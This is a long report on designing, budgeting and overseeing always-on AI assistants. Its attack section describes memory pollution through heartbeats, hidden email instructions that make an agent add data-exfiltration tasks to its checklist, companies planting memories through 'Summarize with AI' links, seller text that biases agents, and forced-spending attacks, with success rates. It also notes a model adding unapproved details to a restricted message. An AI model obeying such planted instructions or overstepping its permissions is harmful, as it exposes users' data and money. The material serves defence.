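The software has to keep both daily counts in durable storage so that a restart doesn't clear them. If it can't read the counts, it should start no background runs but still let the manager's own requests through. A supervisor program can safely raise a paused run's cap as long as the extra money comes out of the same $3.

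The $250 monthly limit should apply to a workspace created for this assistant, because Anthropic warns that a limit on an account's default workspace may fail to stop sessions in its Managed Agents service. The two daily allowances add up to $248 in a 31-day month. If the manager approves no extra work, reaching the monthly limit would mean that one of the daily counters had failed.

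## Showing the model its budget so that it can pace itself

An enforced cap stops an agent even if its work is unfinished, as when the ten-cent cap in Avilla's demonstration left the brief unwritten. If the model had known its limit, it might have made two or three searches and written a short brief. With an advisory budget, the developer sets a number of tokens for the job and the model sees how many are left as it works, though it may still go over.

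### Effort settings

Developers can also influence spending without giving the model a token budget. Anthropic's *Effort* describes a setting with five levels, from low to max, that controls how thoroughly Claude works on a response. The default is medium for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and high for Anthropic's other models. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still reasons about a hard problem, but less than at high effort.

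According to Anthropic, effort sets how deeply the model reasons at each step, while a task budget sets how much work it does in total. The two overlap because Claude also makes fewer tool calls at lower effort. With long agent prompts at low effort, Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, stop early or leave out a check. That could be a problem for a heartbeat because its purpose is to check things.

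On several current models, developers can change the effort level during a conversation without losing the prompt cache, whereas a handover from Haiku to Opus loses it. The manager's assistant could make its half-hourly checks with Opus 5.5 at low effort and switch to a higher level when an email needs real work.

OpenAI has a similar setting with up to seven levels, from none to max, although GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't accept none. A separate "pro" mode does more work on each answer and bills for all of it. Google calls its Gemini equivalent a thinking level, according to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the documentation for a programming library that connects to several providers. These settings control how hard the model thinks but don't show it how much of its allowance is left. A developer who wants a countdown on these models can have the agent's software add one to the context after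 each turn.

| Setting | What it covers | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | How thoroughly the model works on each response | There is no limit |
| Task budget | New tokens over a whole job | The model should wrap up, but may go over |
| max_tokens | Output from one request | The provider cuts the response off |

### Task budgets

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes how a developer can give Claude a token budget for a whole job. Anthropic's servers insert a countdown into the conversation, and Claude uses it to decide what to do first and when to finish. The count includes reasoning, tool calls, tool results and the final answer. The minimum budget is 20,000 tokens.

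Anthropic shows the countdown only to the model, so a developer who wants to track the remaining budget has to add up the tokens separately.

As of December 2026, task budgets are in beta for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and several older models, but not for Sonnet 5. They don't work in Claude Code, Cowork or Managed Agents. Managed Agents has a session cap but doesn't show the model a countdown. A developer who wants both has to run the agent loop and enforce the cap with their own software.

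Anthropic's example starts with a budget of 100,000 tokens and a request to check some code for security problems. Claude finishes in three turns.

| Turn | New tool results | Claude's output | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 81,000 |

The developer's software sends about 20,820 tokens of input over the three turns because it resends the conversation each time. About 16,800 of those are repeats, and the countdown does not include them. If it did, the budget would fall faster each turn as the transcript grew, even if the model did the same amount of new work.

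The countdown therefore measures work rather than cost. In the ten-turn example near the start of this report, the provider bills for 190,000 input tokens, but a task budget would fall by only about 20,000.

If the developer's software replaces old messages with a summary, Anthropic's servers can no longer count the tokens Claude spent on them, and the countdown would start again from the full budget. The developer therefore has to supply the remaining budget. In Anthropic's example, the total is 128,000 tokens and the deleted messages account for 45,000, so the software reports 83,000 remaining. It does not subtract the new summary or any messages it has kept, because the servers count those. When Anthropic's servers summarise the conversation in the middle of a job, the countdown continues without this step.

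Anthropic recommends setting the budget once and leaving it unchanged. If a developer lowers the remaining figure on every request while the software still sends the full history, this subtracts the same tokens twice, and Claude finishes too early. Each change also prevents Anthropic from reusing the cached context.

Each heartbeat in a long-running session begins with a new message, so it should get a fresh budget, but the countdown currently includes earlier history that is still in the context. If the budget is small and the transcript is long, the assistant might start a check with almost no budget left. Starting a new session for each heartbeat avoids this.

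### Budgets that are too small

Claude may exceed a task budget if stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing. For example, an assistant that had told only some people about a new meeting time could still write to the rest, whereas at a session cap it would pause halfway.

Anthropic has warned that Claude may refuse a task, cut it down drastically or stop with a partial result if it sees a budget that is much too small, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding job that would take hours. During the day, the user would see the refusal and could raise the budget. But if the manager finds no notes in the morning, she can't tell whether there was nothing to prepare or the budget was too small, unless the software reports the reason.

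To choose a budget, Anthropic suggests running typical tasks without one, recording how many tokens they use, and starting with a figure that covers 99% of the tasks. Such a budget mainly affects unusually long runs. For the manager's assistant, even the minimum budget is more than a typical run needs. An empty check produces 200 tokens, and a typical run with real work adds about 18,000, so the countdown would matter only on runs much longer than usual.

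### Agents' estimates of the work left

A countdown shows the model how many tokens it has left. To pace itself, the model also has to estimate how many the rest of the job will take. Bai and colleagues found that models' estimates before a task were usually too low, but a model might estimate better once it has seen part of the work.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models could estimate what they still needed to finish a task. They recorded each agent working on a task, then replayed the recording up to each step and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model had to give a range or declare the task impossible. Replaying the runs kept the tokens spent on estimates separate from those spent on the task.

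The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, questions that require several searches, software repairs from SWE-bench, and the management of a simulated warehouse. In the warehouse, the agents estimated money, time and storage space instead of tokens. For runs that succeeded, each range received the score

1 − (upper limit − lower limit) / R

where R is the amount the agent actually went on to use. A range that missed R scored zero, as did one wider than R itself. If an agent needed 1,000 more tokens, a range of 800 to 1,100 scored 0.7. A range of 0 to 2,000 was correct but scored nothing, because it was too wide to be useful.

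All five models underestimated more often than they overestimated, on all four kinds of task. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

The researchers also calculated what would happen if the software stopped each run the first time the model declared the task impossible. The first two columns of figures are for software repairs, and the last two combine all the tasks.

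| Model | Repairs completed | Ranges containing the true figure | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% | 28.2% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.3% | 6.5% | 38.8% | 4.9% |

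Opus completed the most repairs, but GPT-5.2 gave the best ranges, so the most capable agent isn't necessarily the best at judging its token use. Stopping early saved many tokens on hopeless tasks and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, a small loss for background work, which nobody is waiting for. But the reported savings don't subtract the tokens used to ask for an estimate at every step, and newer models may give different results.

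Training helped with part of the problem. A small Qwen model's accuracy at judging whether it could finish a box puzzle rose from 25.5% to about 90%, but even after further training, the ranges it predicted contained the true figure only 47% of the time. Trained models also kept only 17–36% of their score when Lin and colleagues tested them on a different kind of task. A personal assistant does many kinds of task, so it would probably need broader training.

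### Forecasts from a separate program

A developer can also have a separate program make the forecast. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained small statistical models on records of finished runs. Their program updates its forecast after each request to the agent's model and makes no model calls of its own. On software repairs, the forecasting took a total of 33 milliseconds of computing per run.

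TokenCast takes account of the way agents reread their context. It describes a stretch of work A by the number of requests n_A, the growth in the context g_A, and the remaining cost b_A, which is whatever the stretch uses beyond rereading its opening context of L tokens. If a second stretch B follows, the total number of tokens is

(n_A + n_B) × L + b_A + b_B + n_B × g_A

The last term is the number of extra tokens the agent reads because new material stays in its context. If the agent adds a 6,000-token report to its context and then makes ten more requests, it reads 60,000 extra tokens.

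Ouyang and colleagues used 11,712 runs by six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 240 tasks. Before a run began, TokenCast's average error was about 2% larger than that of the best competing method. During the run, its error, measured after each request, was about 28% smaller. For GPT-5.4's software repairs, TokenCast's average error was 144,000 tokens at the start and 80,000 during the run, compared with 152,000 and 126,000 for the agent's own estimates.

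The researchers also compared ranges that were meant to contain the true token count 90% of the time. Before a task started, TokenCast's ranges contained it 82.0% of the time and the agents' own ranges 52.7%. This was partly because TokenCast's ranges were about twice as wide, averaging 752,500 tokens. Such a range can help a developer decide how much money to set aside, but it's too wide to show a model exactly when to start writing its conclusion.

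In replays of 288 software repairs, stopping runs according to the forecast used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget, and the same share of runs reached their recorded end. The replays didn't measure whether the agent solved the problem.

The program also needs examples of the kind of work it is forecasting. On a kind of task it had not seen, its forecasts during a run had 47% more error than the agents' own estimates. After training on 20 tasks of that kind, its forecasts had 15% less error than the agents' estimates. The manager's assistant could collect 20 examples of meeting preparation within a few weeks, but it would have none for an unusual errand.

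### Training agents to keep to a budget

Showing a model its budget does little if training has never rewarded it for staying within one. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3.5 models (4 and 9 billion parameters) to work within stated budgets. The agents mainly did errands in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that they operate by writing code. They saw their total budget at the start and the amount left after every turn. The researchers trained separate versions for budgets measured in turns, tool calls and tokens.

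Before this training, the larger model completed only 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 turns, and the smaller one 19%. When the budget was set in tokens, the larger model stayed within it in fewer than half of its runs. Training that rewarded only success improved the results, but the agents still tended to exceed their budgets.

Lamb and colleagues therefore compared ways of penalising it. The last column gives the average difference, in percentage points, between each method's share of tasks completed within budget and the best method's share at the same budget.

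| Method | What happens if the agent goes over budget in training | Gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Trunc | The software stops the run at the limit | 7.56 |
| Gate-Neg | The reward is −1, even if the agent completes the task | 6.00 |
| Gate | The reward is 0, even if the agent completes the task | 3.33 |
| Dual | The reward falls with the size and frequency of overspending | 2.92 |

Under the Dual method, an agent that uses C tokens with a budget of B receives, if it goes over,

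R − Λ − ½ × min(C/B − 1, 1)

where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Λ is a penalty of up to 0.5 that rises when the agent exceeds that budget too often. If Λ is 0.3 and the agent completes the task after spending 20% too much, it receives 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6.

Stopping agents at the limit during training worked worse than letting them continue past it and giving them no reward. Lamb and colleagues suggest that agents learn from seeing what happens after they overspend, which a cutoff prevents. An enforced cap can therefore limit an agent's spending without teaching it to plan.

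The trained agents made more tool calls per turn when they had fewer turns, averaging about 1.9 with a budget of ten turns and about 1.5 with a budget of 32. Agents trained only for success made about one call per turn whatever the budget. The improvement also carried over, without retraining, to ASTRA, a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks involving email, calendars and contacts.

Gate-Neg generally produced the fewest overruns, but it trains an agent to prefer failing within budget to succeeding just outside it. That preference is reasonable for optional research but bad for a half-finished job, such as telling people about a new meeting time. No method kept every run within budget, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict limit still needs a cutoff. They tested only small models from one family, mostly with one training run per method. Larger models may need less training, and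 they cite earlier work in which search agents built on large models used a stated budget better when they also planned and checked their work.

### Managing a limited context

An agent may also have to keep its context below a certain size. *ContextBudget* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents to do this. Before the software loads a new search result, it tells the agent how much space is left and how long the result is. The agent then decides whether to summarise none, some or all of its history. For example, if the limit is 8,000 tokens and the context holds 6,500, the agent must cut the context to 5,500 before a 2,500-token result can be loaded.

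During training, the agents received a reward only if they stayed within the token limit on every turn, and the limit gradually fell from 8,000 to 4,000. The hardest test combined 32 separate questions into one task, scored out of 32. With an 8,000-token limit, the trained version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 4.5, the best competing method scored 2.8, and the same Qwen model without the training scored 0.2.

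Wu and colleagues also gave the space figures to a search agent that could not summarise its history, and its results barely improved. Their own agent did much worse without the figures. A budget helps only if the model can act on it, such as by summarising, combining tool calls or choosing a shorter plan.

A limit on context size doesn't limit total spending, since an agent can fill and summarise its context any number of times. It does make each later request cheaper, although each summary invalidates part of the prompt cache. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, found that when reading and reasoning share a token limit, extra reading helps only if it adds more than the reasoning it displaces would have.

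### Combining a budget with a cap

An advisory budget makes a run more likely to end with a usable result. The cap limits spending when the model ignores the budget or misjudges the job. For this to work, the budget has to be smaller than the cap.

Suppose the manager's assistant has the 50-cent run cap from the earlier example and a task budget of 30,000 tokens. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, including 500 of output, the model can take 15 turns, which cost about 41 cents on Opus 5.5 with caching. That leaves about nine cents for saving its notes or sending a last message. With a task budget of 60,000 tokens, the cap would stop the run long before the countdown ran low. The assistant should use the same task budget for every check to preserve the cache.

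### When to stop work that nobody requested

A person in a chat can say "enough" or stop reading. Nobody does this in a background run, and the model can't determine from its token budget when the result is good enough. The budget may even lead it to continue. The agents that Lamb and colleagues trained generally used more turns and tokens when they had a larger budget. That helped them complete more tasks, but a background assistant has no fixed task and can always find something else to look up.

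Background work therefore also needs a stopping rule based on expected value. Before each new piece of work, the assistant could estimate the chance p that it will help the user, the value v if it does, the token cost c, and the cost r of the user's time to read the result. It should continue only if

p × v > c + r

Unlike ProAct's value threshold, this rule accounts for the cost of the work. The figures below for the budget meeting are illustrative, with the manager's time valued at 80 cents a minute.

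| Next piece of work | Chance that it helps | Time saved if it does | Expected value | Tokens | Reading time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find out why travel is over budget | 60% | 10 minutes | $4.80 | $0.10 | $0.80 | Continue |
| Summarise earlier emails with the invitees | 30% | 5 minutes | $1.20 | $0.10 | $0.80 | Continue |
| Compare travel costs at other companies | 10% | 5 minutes | $0.40 | $0.20 | $1.60 | Stop |

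The third piece of work would cost only 20 cents in tokens, and the assistant might have plenty of budget left. The main reason not to do it is that the manager would have to spend two minutes reading the result. As tokens get cheaper, more of these decisions will depend on the user's time, and a rule that counts only tokens will allow more work that nobody wants to read.

The estimates are the least reliable part, since models tend to be optimistic about their own work. The software can correct some of them with records. If the manager opened three of the last ten sets of notes, the chance that the next set will help her is probably closer to 30% than to the 60% a model might assume. A program like TokenCast could estimate how many tokens a familiar job will use. Ordinary code can account for deadlines, for example by giving notes for a nine o'clock meeting almost no value at ten.

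No one seems to have tested a complete rule of this kind on a background assistant. The closest is the BAGEN experiment, in which the software stopped a run when the model declared the task impossible. That rule ends some hopeless runs, but it wouldn't stop an assistant that has already written good notes and keeps adding to them. Until there is better evidence, the enforced cap should be low enough that the user can accept losing all of it to a bad estimate.

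## Attacks that exploit background runs

A background assistant reads text from strangers and spends its owner's money while nobody is watching. Attackers can plant misleading text where the assistant will read it, so that it later gives its user bad advice or does something harmful. They can also raise the owner's bill by making the assistant use far more tokens than its work requires.

### How planted text reaches the user

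Prompt injection is text planted in the material a model reads that the model mistakes for instructions. A false statement can also be enough for an attack. Suppose a newsletter in the manager's inbox wrongly says that the railway has ended its corporate discount. If she asked about rail fares, the assistant would probably find and cite the newsletter, and she could judge the source herself. In a background run, the assistant reads the newsletter overnight and saves a note that the discount has ended. When she asks about travel costs a week later, it states the claim as fact without citing the newsletter.

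A shared session makes this worse. OpenClaw's heartbeats normally run in the main session, so whatever a heartbeat reads becomes context for the manager's next question, even if the assistant never saves it. By default, the chat window doesn't show the heartbeat's prompt or tool results, so she has never seen the newsletter. If she then asks the assistant to save what it learned today, that includes the newsletter.

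Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, tested such an attack on a January 2026 version of OpenClaw. They built a private copy of Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, and had five agents browse it during heartbeats. The agents all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 but had different personalities. In nine test cases, a post recommended software with a known security flaw, praised a fictional financial service with a hidden weakness, or cited an academic paper that doesn't exist. None of the posts told the agents to do anything.

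The researchers first asked a related question in the same session, right after the heartbeat. When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it, the bold agent followed the false advice 61% of the time and the sceptical one did so 17% of the time. The comments had more influence than the moderator's status, which helps attackers, since opening several accounts is easier than becoming a moderator. Giving the agents web search made little difference overall.

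The researchers then tested whether the false claims would last. During the heartbeat, the agent either went straight to the false post or browsed a feed in which one post in 20 was false. After some unrelated tasks, the user asked the agent, in stronger or weaker terms, to save its memories, and then asked a related question in a new session.

| Request to save | False post alone: saved | False post alone: misled a new session | One post in 20: saved | One post in 20: misled a new session |
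|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Request to review the whole session | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

With web search available in the new session, the highest rates of misleading answers fell from 75.6% to 42.2% and from 17.8% to 11.1%.

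The two columns on the right, which are closer to normal use, show a much smaller risk. The agents also saved nothing false unless the user asked them to save something. But a nightly review works much like the strongest request in the table, so an assistant that runs one may be at risk every night. Zhang and colleagues didn't test automatic reviews, and they used only one small model, which also judged the answers.

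### Planted tasks that return with every heartbeat

An attacker can do more damage by getting the agent to change its own standing instructions. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads an email while sorting its user's inbox. The email contains a hidden instruction to add a task to the agent's heartbeat checklist. The agent adds it and finishes sorting the mail. At later heartbeats, it sends the user's private data to the attacker, who doesn't have to do anything more.

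The researchers used Nanobot, a small agent program similar to OpenClaw, to test 30 attacks on the heartbeat checklist and 36 on long-term memory. The table shows percentages of all attempts.

| Model | Added to checklist | Carried out at first heartbeat | Carried out at fifth heartbeat | Saved to memory | Acted on in fifth later session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 93.3% | 76.7% | 70.0% | 66.7% | 41.7% |
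| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 56.7% | 50.0% | 47.2% | 36.1% |
| GLM-5 | 40.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

The models differed greatly in how often they saved the planted task. Once it was on the checklist, all five usually carried it out, and the rates fell only slightly over five heartbeats. Nanobot's heartbeat prompt probably contributes, because it includes an instruction to carry out each task without asking for confirmation. With a heartbeat every half hour, a single email could trigger the same harmful action 48 times a day.

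Xu and colleagues also tested three defences that consist of text shown to the model. A general warning to be careful with saved material stopped Sonnet from saving any planted task, but lowered its score on ordinary work by 9.3 percentage points. The same warning made the memory attacks on Qwen more successful. Agents told that they could inspect their files and delete suspicious entries never deleted any. Labelling the files as untrusted reduced the attack success rate from 16.7% to 3.0% on Sonnet and from 66.7% to 48.5% on Qwen, almost entirely because the models saved fewer planted tasks. The label rarely stopped them from carrying out a task they had already saved.

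### Companies that promote themselves to assistants

Attempts to plant memories also happen outside experiments. Microsoft (2026) examined links from 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to do this. The companies hid the prompts behind links such as "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, and some offered health or financial advice.

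Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and says their effect varied between assistants and over time. The attempts also relied on a user clicking, which an attack on a background run doesn't need. No one seems to have documented a comparable campaign against background runs, and the published evidence of attacks on them comes from experiments. But a company that hides such a request behind a button could just as easily put it in a newsletter that a background run reads.

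A seller can also influence an assistant without changing its memory. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the seller controls only the text about its own product. The seller uses this text to instruct the assistant to favour the product, connect it to what the assistant knows about the user, and offer help with the next step. The seller never sees the user's data, but the assistant uses that data to promote the product.

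The researchers tested GPT-5 as the assistant in three proactive-agent environments, with six models playing the user. They ran 144 simulated decisions per condition for each combination of environment and user model. Compared with neutral text, the seller's text raised the share of decisions in favour of the product by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in the three environments. Real people might be harder to persuade. This attack is hard to detect because every claim about the product can be true. If the manager's assistant compares hotels overnight, its software could pass on only prices, locations and cancellation terms, and leave out the hotels' own descriptions.

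### Defences against planted content

Running background work in a separate session is the easiest defence. It keeps the newsletter out of the manager's conversation, so her request to save the day's lessons no longer covers it. But it doesn't protect her from anything the background run itself saves. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, every heartbeat started in a fresh session, and the planted tasks still worked because they were in the agent's files.

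In February 2026, OpenClaw's developers proposed a narrower fix that removes heartbeats ending in HEARTBEAT_OK from the transcript. Heartbeats with something to report remain in the shared session.

The software can also record each memory's provenance, meaning where it came from. Judging a memory by its wording alone is unreliable, because an attacker can write confidently. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) proposes this rule:

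trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the content)

If a stranger's email scores 0.2 for its source and 0.9 for its content, the resulting memory gets 0.2. *SMSR* (2026) proves that no filter applied when an agent retrieves its memories can offer a meaningful guarantee against an adaptive attacker unless the filter uses provenance.

An assistant also has to keep track of where information came from when it rewrites that information. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites work showing that an agent's own summaries can make planted content look legitimate. For example, a nightly review might merge the newsletter's claim with the manager's notes on rail travel, and the result would look like her own information.

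*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes a possible attack that starts with an email recommending a daily health check for the user's computer. The email includes a web address that belongs to the attacker, and the assistant saves a summary of it. Days later, the user asks the assistant to set up "that daily healthcheck we got the email about", and it creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address. The software allows the job because the request came from the owner.

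In Maloyan and Namiot's proposed defence, every summary keeps a record of the sources of all the material it was made from. Before a consequential action, such as sending a message or creating a scheduled job, software outside the model checks those sources. If any is untrusted, the owner has to approve that exact action, and the approval works only once. Maloyan and Namiot haven't yet measured how well this stops attacks. It could also require many approvals, because it counts everything in the session's context as a possible influence. After reading one stranger's email, an assistant would need approval for every such action in the rest of the session, unless the software removed the email from the context.

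Another defence is to review memories before the assistant can use them. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes keeping new, untrusted memories apart from trusted ones and letting software control which move across. The trusted memories would have to be short, structured entries, so the assistant would lose some useful detail. The review has to check for more than suspicious wording. When Xu and colleagues repeated their memory attacks on Hermes, its built-in scanner flagged none of the 89 files containing planted text, although the attacks succeeded less often there for other reasons. A human reviewer might also approve the note about the rail discount, since it looks like an ordinary fact, unless the software showed that it came from a newsletter.

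Giving unattended runs fewer tools limits the damage when the other defences fail. If the overnight assistant can read mail and write drafts but can't send anything, a planted task can't make it email the manager's files to a stranger. Web requests can also carry data out, so the software should restrict them to approved addresses. It should also stop the assistant from editing its checklist during any run that reads outside material. These limits don't stop a false claim about rail fares from reaching the morning's notes, so the manager still needs to see the sources of important claims.

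### Forced spending

The first attacks of this kind targeted a single answer. *OverThink* (2025) showed that decoy problems placed in text a model retrieves can make the model reason much longer while still giving the expected answer. The only sign to the user may be a delay, which nobody notices in an overnight run. Common defences, such as filtering and paraphrasing the text, were largely ineffective.

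More recent attacks make the agent take more turns. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) uses a malicious tool server whose replies draw agents into long chains of tool calls. A max_tokens setting doesn't prevent this, because each response can be short. *Clawdrain* (Dong et al., 2026) uses a malicious OpenClaw skill, an add-on that teaches the agent a new task, to make the agent complete a pointless verification procedure before it releases the answer. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) assumes that an attacker controls the results of a tool the user has already approved. The results contain padding and prompt the agent to ask for more. The agent then rereads all of it on every later turn, which adds to the bill each time.

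| Attack | What the attacker controls | What increased | Measured increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OverThink* | Text the model retrieves | Reasoning tokens | Up to 46 times |
| Zhou and colleagues | A tool server | Cost per query | Up to 658 times |
| Dong and colleagues | An installed skill | Input tokens, compared with a normal request | 2.7 to 16.4 times |
| Zhang, Xia and colleagues | Results from an approved tool | Total input, compared with the first request | Up to 14,293 times |

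These figures aren't comparable, because each study used a different baseline. The last one looks especially large because total input always grows over a long run. In the harmless ten-turn example near the start of this report, the model reads 19 times as many tokens as its first request contained. The dollar amounts are easier to interpret. The most expensive attack in *Persistent Billable State* cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive normal session.

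The increase in *Clawdrain* is smaller, but a skill can affect every run that uses it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cost of a request rose from 19 cents to between 74 cents and $1.01, and at the highest setting the agent didn't return the right answer. Dong and colleagues switched off heartbeats during the tests to avoid runaway bills. If such a skill made all the background work of the manager's assistant five times as expensive, the daily cost would rise from $1.46 to $7.30.

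No one seems to have documented a deliberate attack of this kind on a real user's assistant. Zhang, Xia and colleagues say they don't estimate how common such attacks are.

### From a large bill to lost work

An attacker who forces the assistant to spend tokens can run up a bill of any size if there is no cap. A cap limits the bill, but the attacker can still use up the budget and stop the assistant from working.

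The manager's assistant can spend $3 a day on unrequested work. It starts a run only if at least $1 remains, and a run that reaches its cap costs 50 to 90 cents. If new emails start runs, three to five malicious ones could end the day's background work. The manager would lose at most $3 and could still make requests herself, but she might go into the budget meeting without her notes.

Ordinary junk mail can have the same effect. If the assistant spends one cent reading and dismissing each email, about 200 junk emails would use up the allowance. A single malicious email might be enough if its run pauses before the software marks it as handled, because the next heartbeat could start on it again. The software should therefore set aside any email whose run reaches the cap and leave it for the manager.

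The software can give mail from unknown senders its own small token budget, with a lower cap per run, so that junk doesn't crowd out useful work. Strangers then can't use up the budget for meeting notes and messages from known colleagues. The disadvantage is that an urgent email from a new client might have to wait until the next day.

The software can also look for signs of an attack before the run reaches its spending cap. Zhang, Xia and colleagues had the software check limits on context size, context growth, tool calls and cost before each new model request. Together, these limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks that the researchers replayed. The growth limit usually took effect first, often by the second turn, and only 2 of 1,050 normal runs triggered it. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that limiting total input and output across all model calls reduced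 such attacks without preventing normal work.

Tight cost limits interrupt more legitimate work. In a separate test by Zhang, Xia and colleagues, a fixed cap of ten cents interrupted 9 of 24 legitimate jobs, each after nine of its ten steps. When the software could raise the cap to 13 or 16 cents after confirming progress, 22 jobs finished. The improvement may be due to the higher cap, the progress checks or both, since the researchers didn't test them separately.

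Shortening old tool results reduces the cost these attacks impose without stopping the job. In tests with two providers, keeping the full results raised the average cost of a session by 21–36%. When the agent needed the earlier information, only 2 of 12 tasks succeeded if the results had been deleted. With short factual summaries in their place, 10 tasks succeeded with one provider and 11 with the other. Ordinary code wrote the summaries without calling a model.

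## Oversight of work nobody asked for

Even without an attacker, an assistant can do damage by misjudging what its user would want. If the manager asks it to move the budget meeting, her request authorises the change, and she will probably check the result within minutes. If the assistant decides on its own at 11:30 p.m. to move the meeting, it has to infer her consent from old instructions and past behaviour. She may have let it move a team lunch last month, but that doesn't show she would let it move a meeting with the finance director.

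She also finds mistakes later. By seven in the morning, her colleagues have had the message for seven and a half hours. An assistant with a half-hourly heartbeat has started 15 more runs by then, and any of them may have built on the mistake.

Reading everything the assistant writes would take too long. By the earlier figures, it writes about 27,600 tokens a day, 9,600 in its 48 checks and 18,000 in the extra turns for real tasks. That is roughly 20,000 words, or an hour and a half of reading, and the tools return another 54,000 tokens. She therefore has to rely mainly on limits set in advance and a short record of what the assistant did.

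### Permissions and approvals

Anthropic lists five basic parts of an always-on agent: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. The outbox delivers the agent's work to the user. If outgoing messages also pass through it, software can hold them until somebody approves them.

The table compares three designs, using the colleague who writes at 11:20 p.m. to say that he can't come at nine.

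| Design | What the assistant does overnight | What the manager does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only run | Finds that everyone is free at ten and leaves a note | Reschedules the meeting herself | Nothing happens until she reads the note |
| Draft held for approval | Also writes the message proposing ten o'clock | Approves or edits it in the morning | She may approve it without reading it |
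| Standing authorisation | Sends the message | Checks the record afterwards | The permission may cover cases she didn't foresee |

A read-only run can't send a wrong message, but it can still save a wrong note that misleads later runs. Anthropic's agent software lets developers control tools and permissions, so they can enforce the restriction in code. The same assistant could then have fewer tools at night than when the manager is chatting with it. According to HatchWorks, however, scheduled tasks in Claude Cowork run with full access to the user's connected tools, so an assistant asked only to summarise mail may be able to do much more.

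**Drafts.** Approval works only if people look at what they approve. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) cites figures that Anthropic published when it made automatic review the default in its coding tool. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. Human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89%.

On those figures, people let through about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands, and the software let through 11. If the two made their mistakes independently, using both would let through between nine and ten. Anthropic sells the automated check, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. A programmer clicking through prompts in the middle of a job may also be less attentive than a manager reading four drafts over breakfast, though the manager would probably do worse with 40 drafts.

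A draft can also go out of date. If the manager approves the proposal at 8:50, the software should check that everyone is still free at ten before acting on it. It can also give each draft an expiry time and delete the draft when that time passes.

The manager could give a standing authorisation such as "Move my meetings when it makes sense." A safer version would let the assistant move meetings at most twice a day and by up to two hours, only if everyone invited is on her team and free. Ordinary code can check these conditions, whereas the first version depends on the model's judgement of what makes sense. Models also exceed narrow permissions, as when Claude Opus 5.5 added details to a message that the user had restricted to two words. In such cases, software can compare the outgoing text with the approved text.

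Users can find it hard to tell how much they have authorised when a product spreads the permission over several settings. 9to5Google describes an example in which a user asks Gemini Spark to plan and manage a business trip to London. Under its schedule, Spark is to notify the user of a flight delay and propose a new itinerary, but the example also includes skills (reusable instructions) for rebooking a room and sending a confirmation. A user who remembered only the schedule would expect a proposal and might be surprised by a new booking.

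Spark's permissions also cover actions with very different consequences, from searching mail and suggesting meeting times to replying to emails, accepting invitations and deleting files. Users can follow its planned, current and completed steps in a panel and take over its remote browser. These controls help only when someone is watching, so oversight of a run at two in the morning depends on the approval rules.

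OpenAI says it runs persistent agents such as OpenClaw internally in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems, and adds automatic review, logging and agent identities. A separate identity is also useful for a personal assistant. If the calendar records changes under the assistant's name, the manager can find and undo them, and she can revoke the assistant's access without losing her own.

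### Privacy

An assistant that looks for useful work has to read far more than one that answers a question. To notice that a budget meeting needs preparation, it must read the calendar and then the mail of people who might be relevant. Spark can draw on the user's mail, calendar, files, location and signed-in websites. Its remote browser automatically saves information, and its remote computer stores data from the code it runs.

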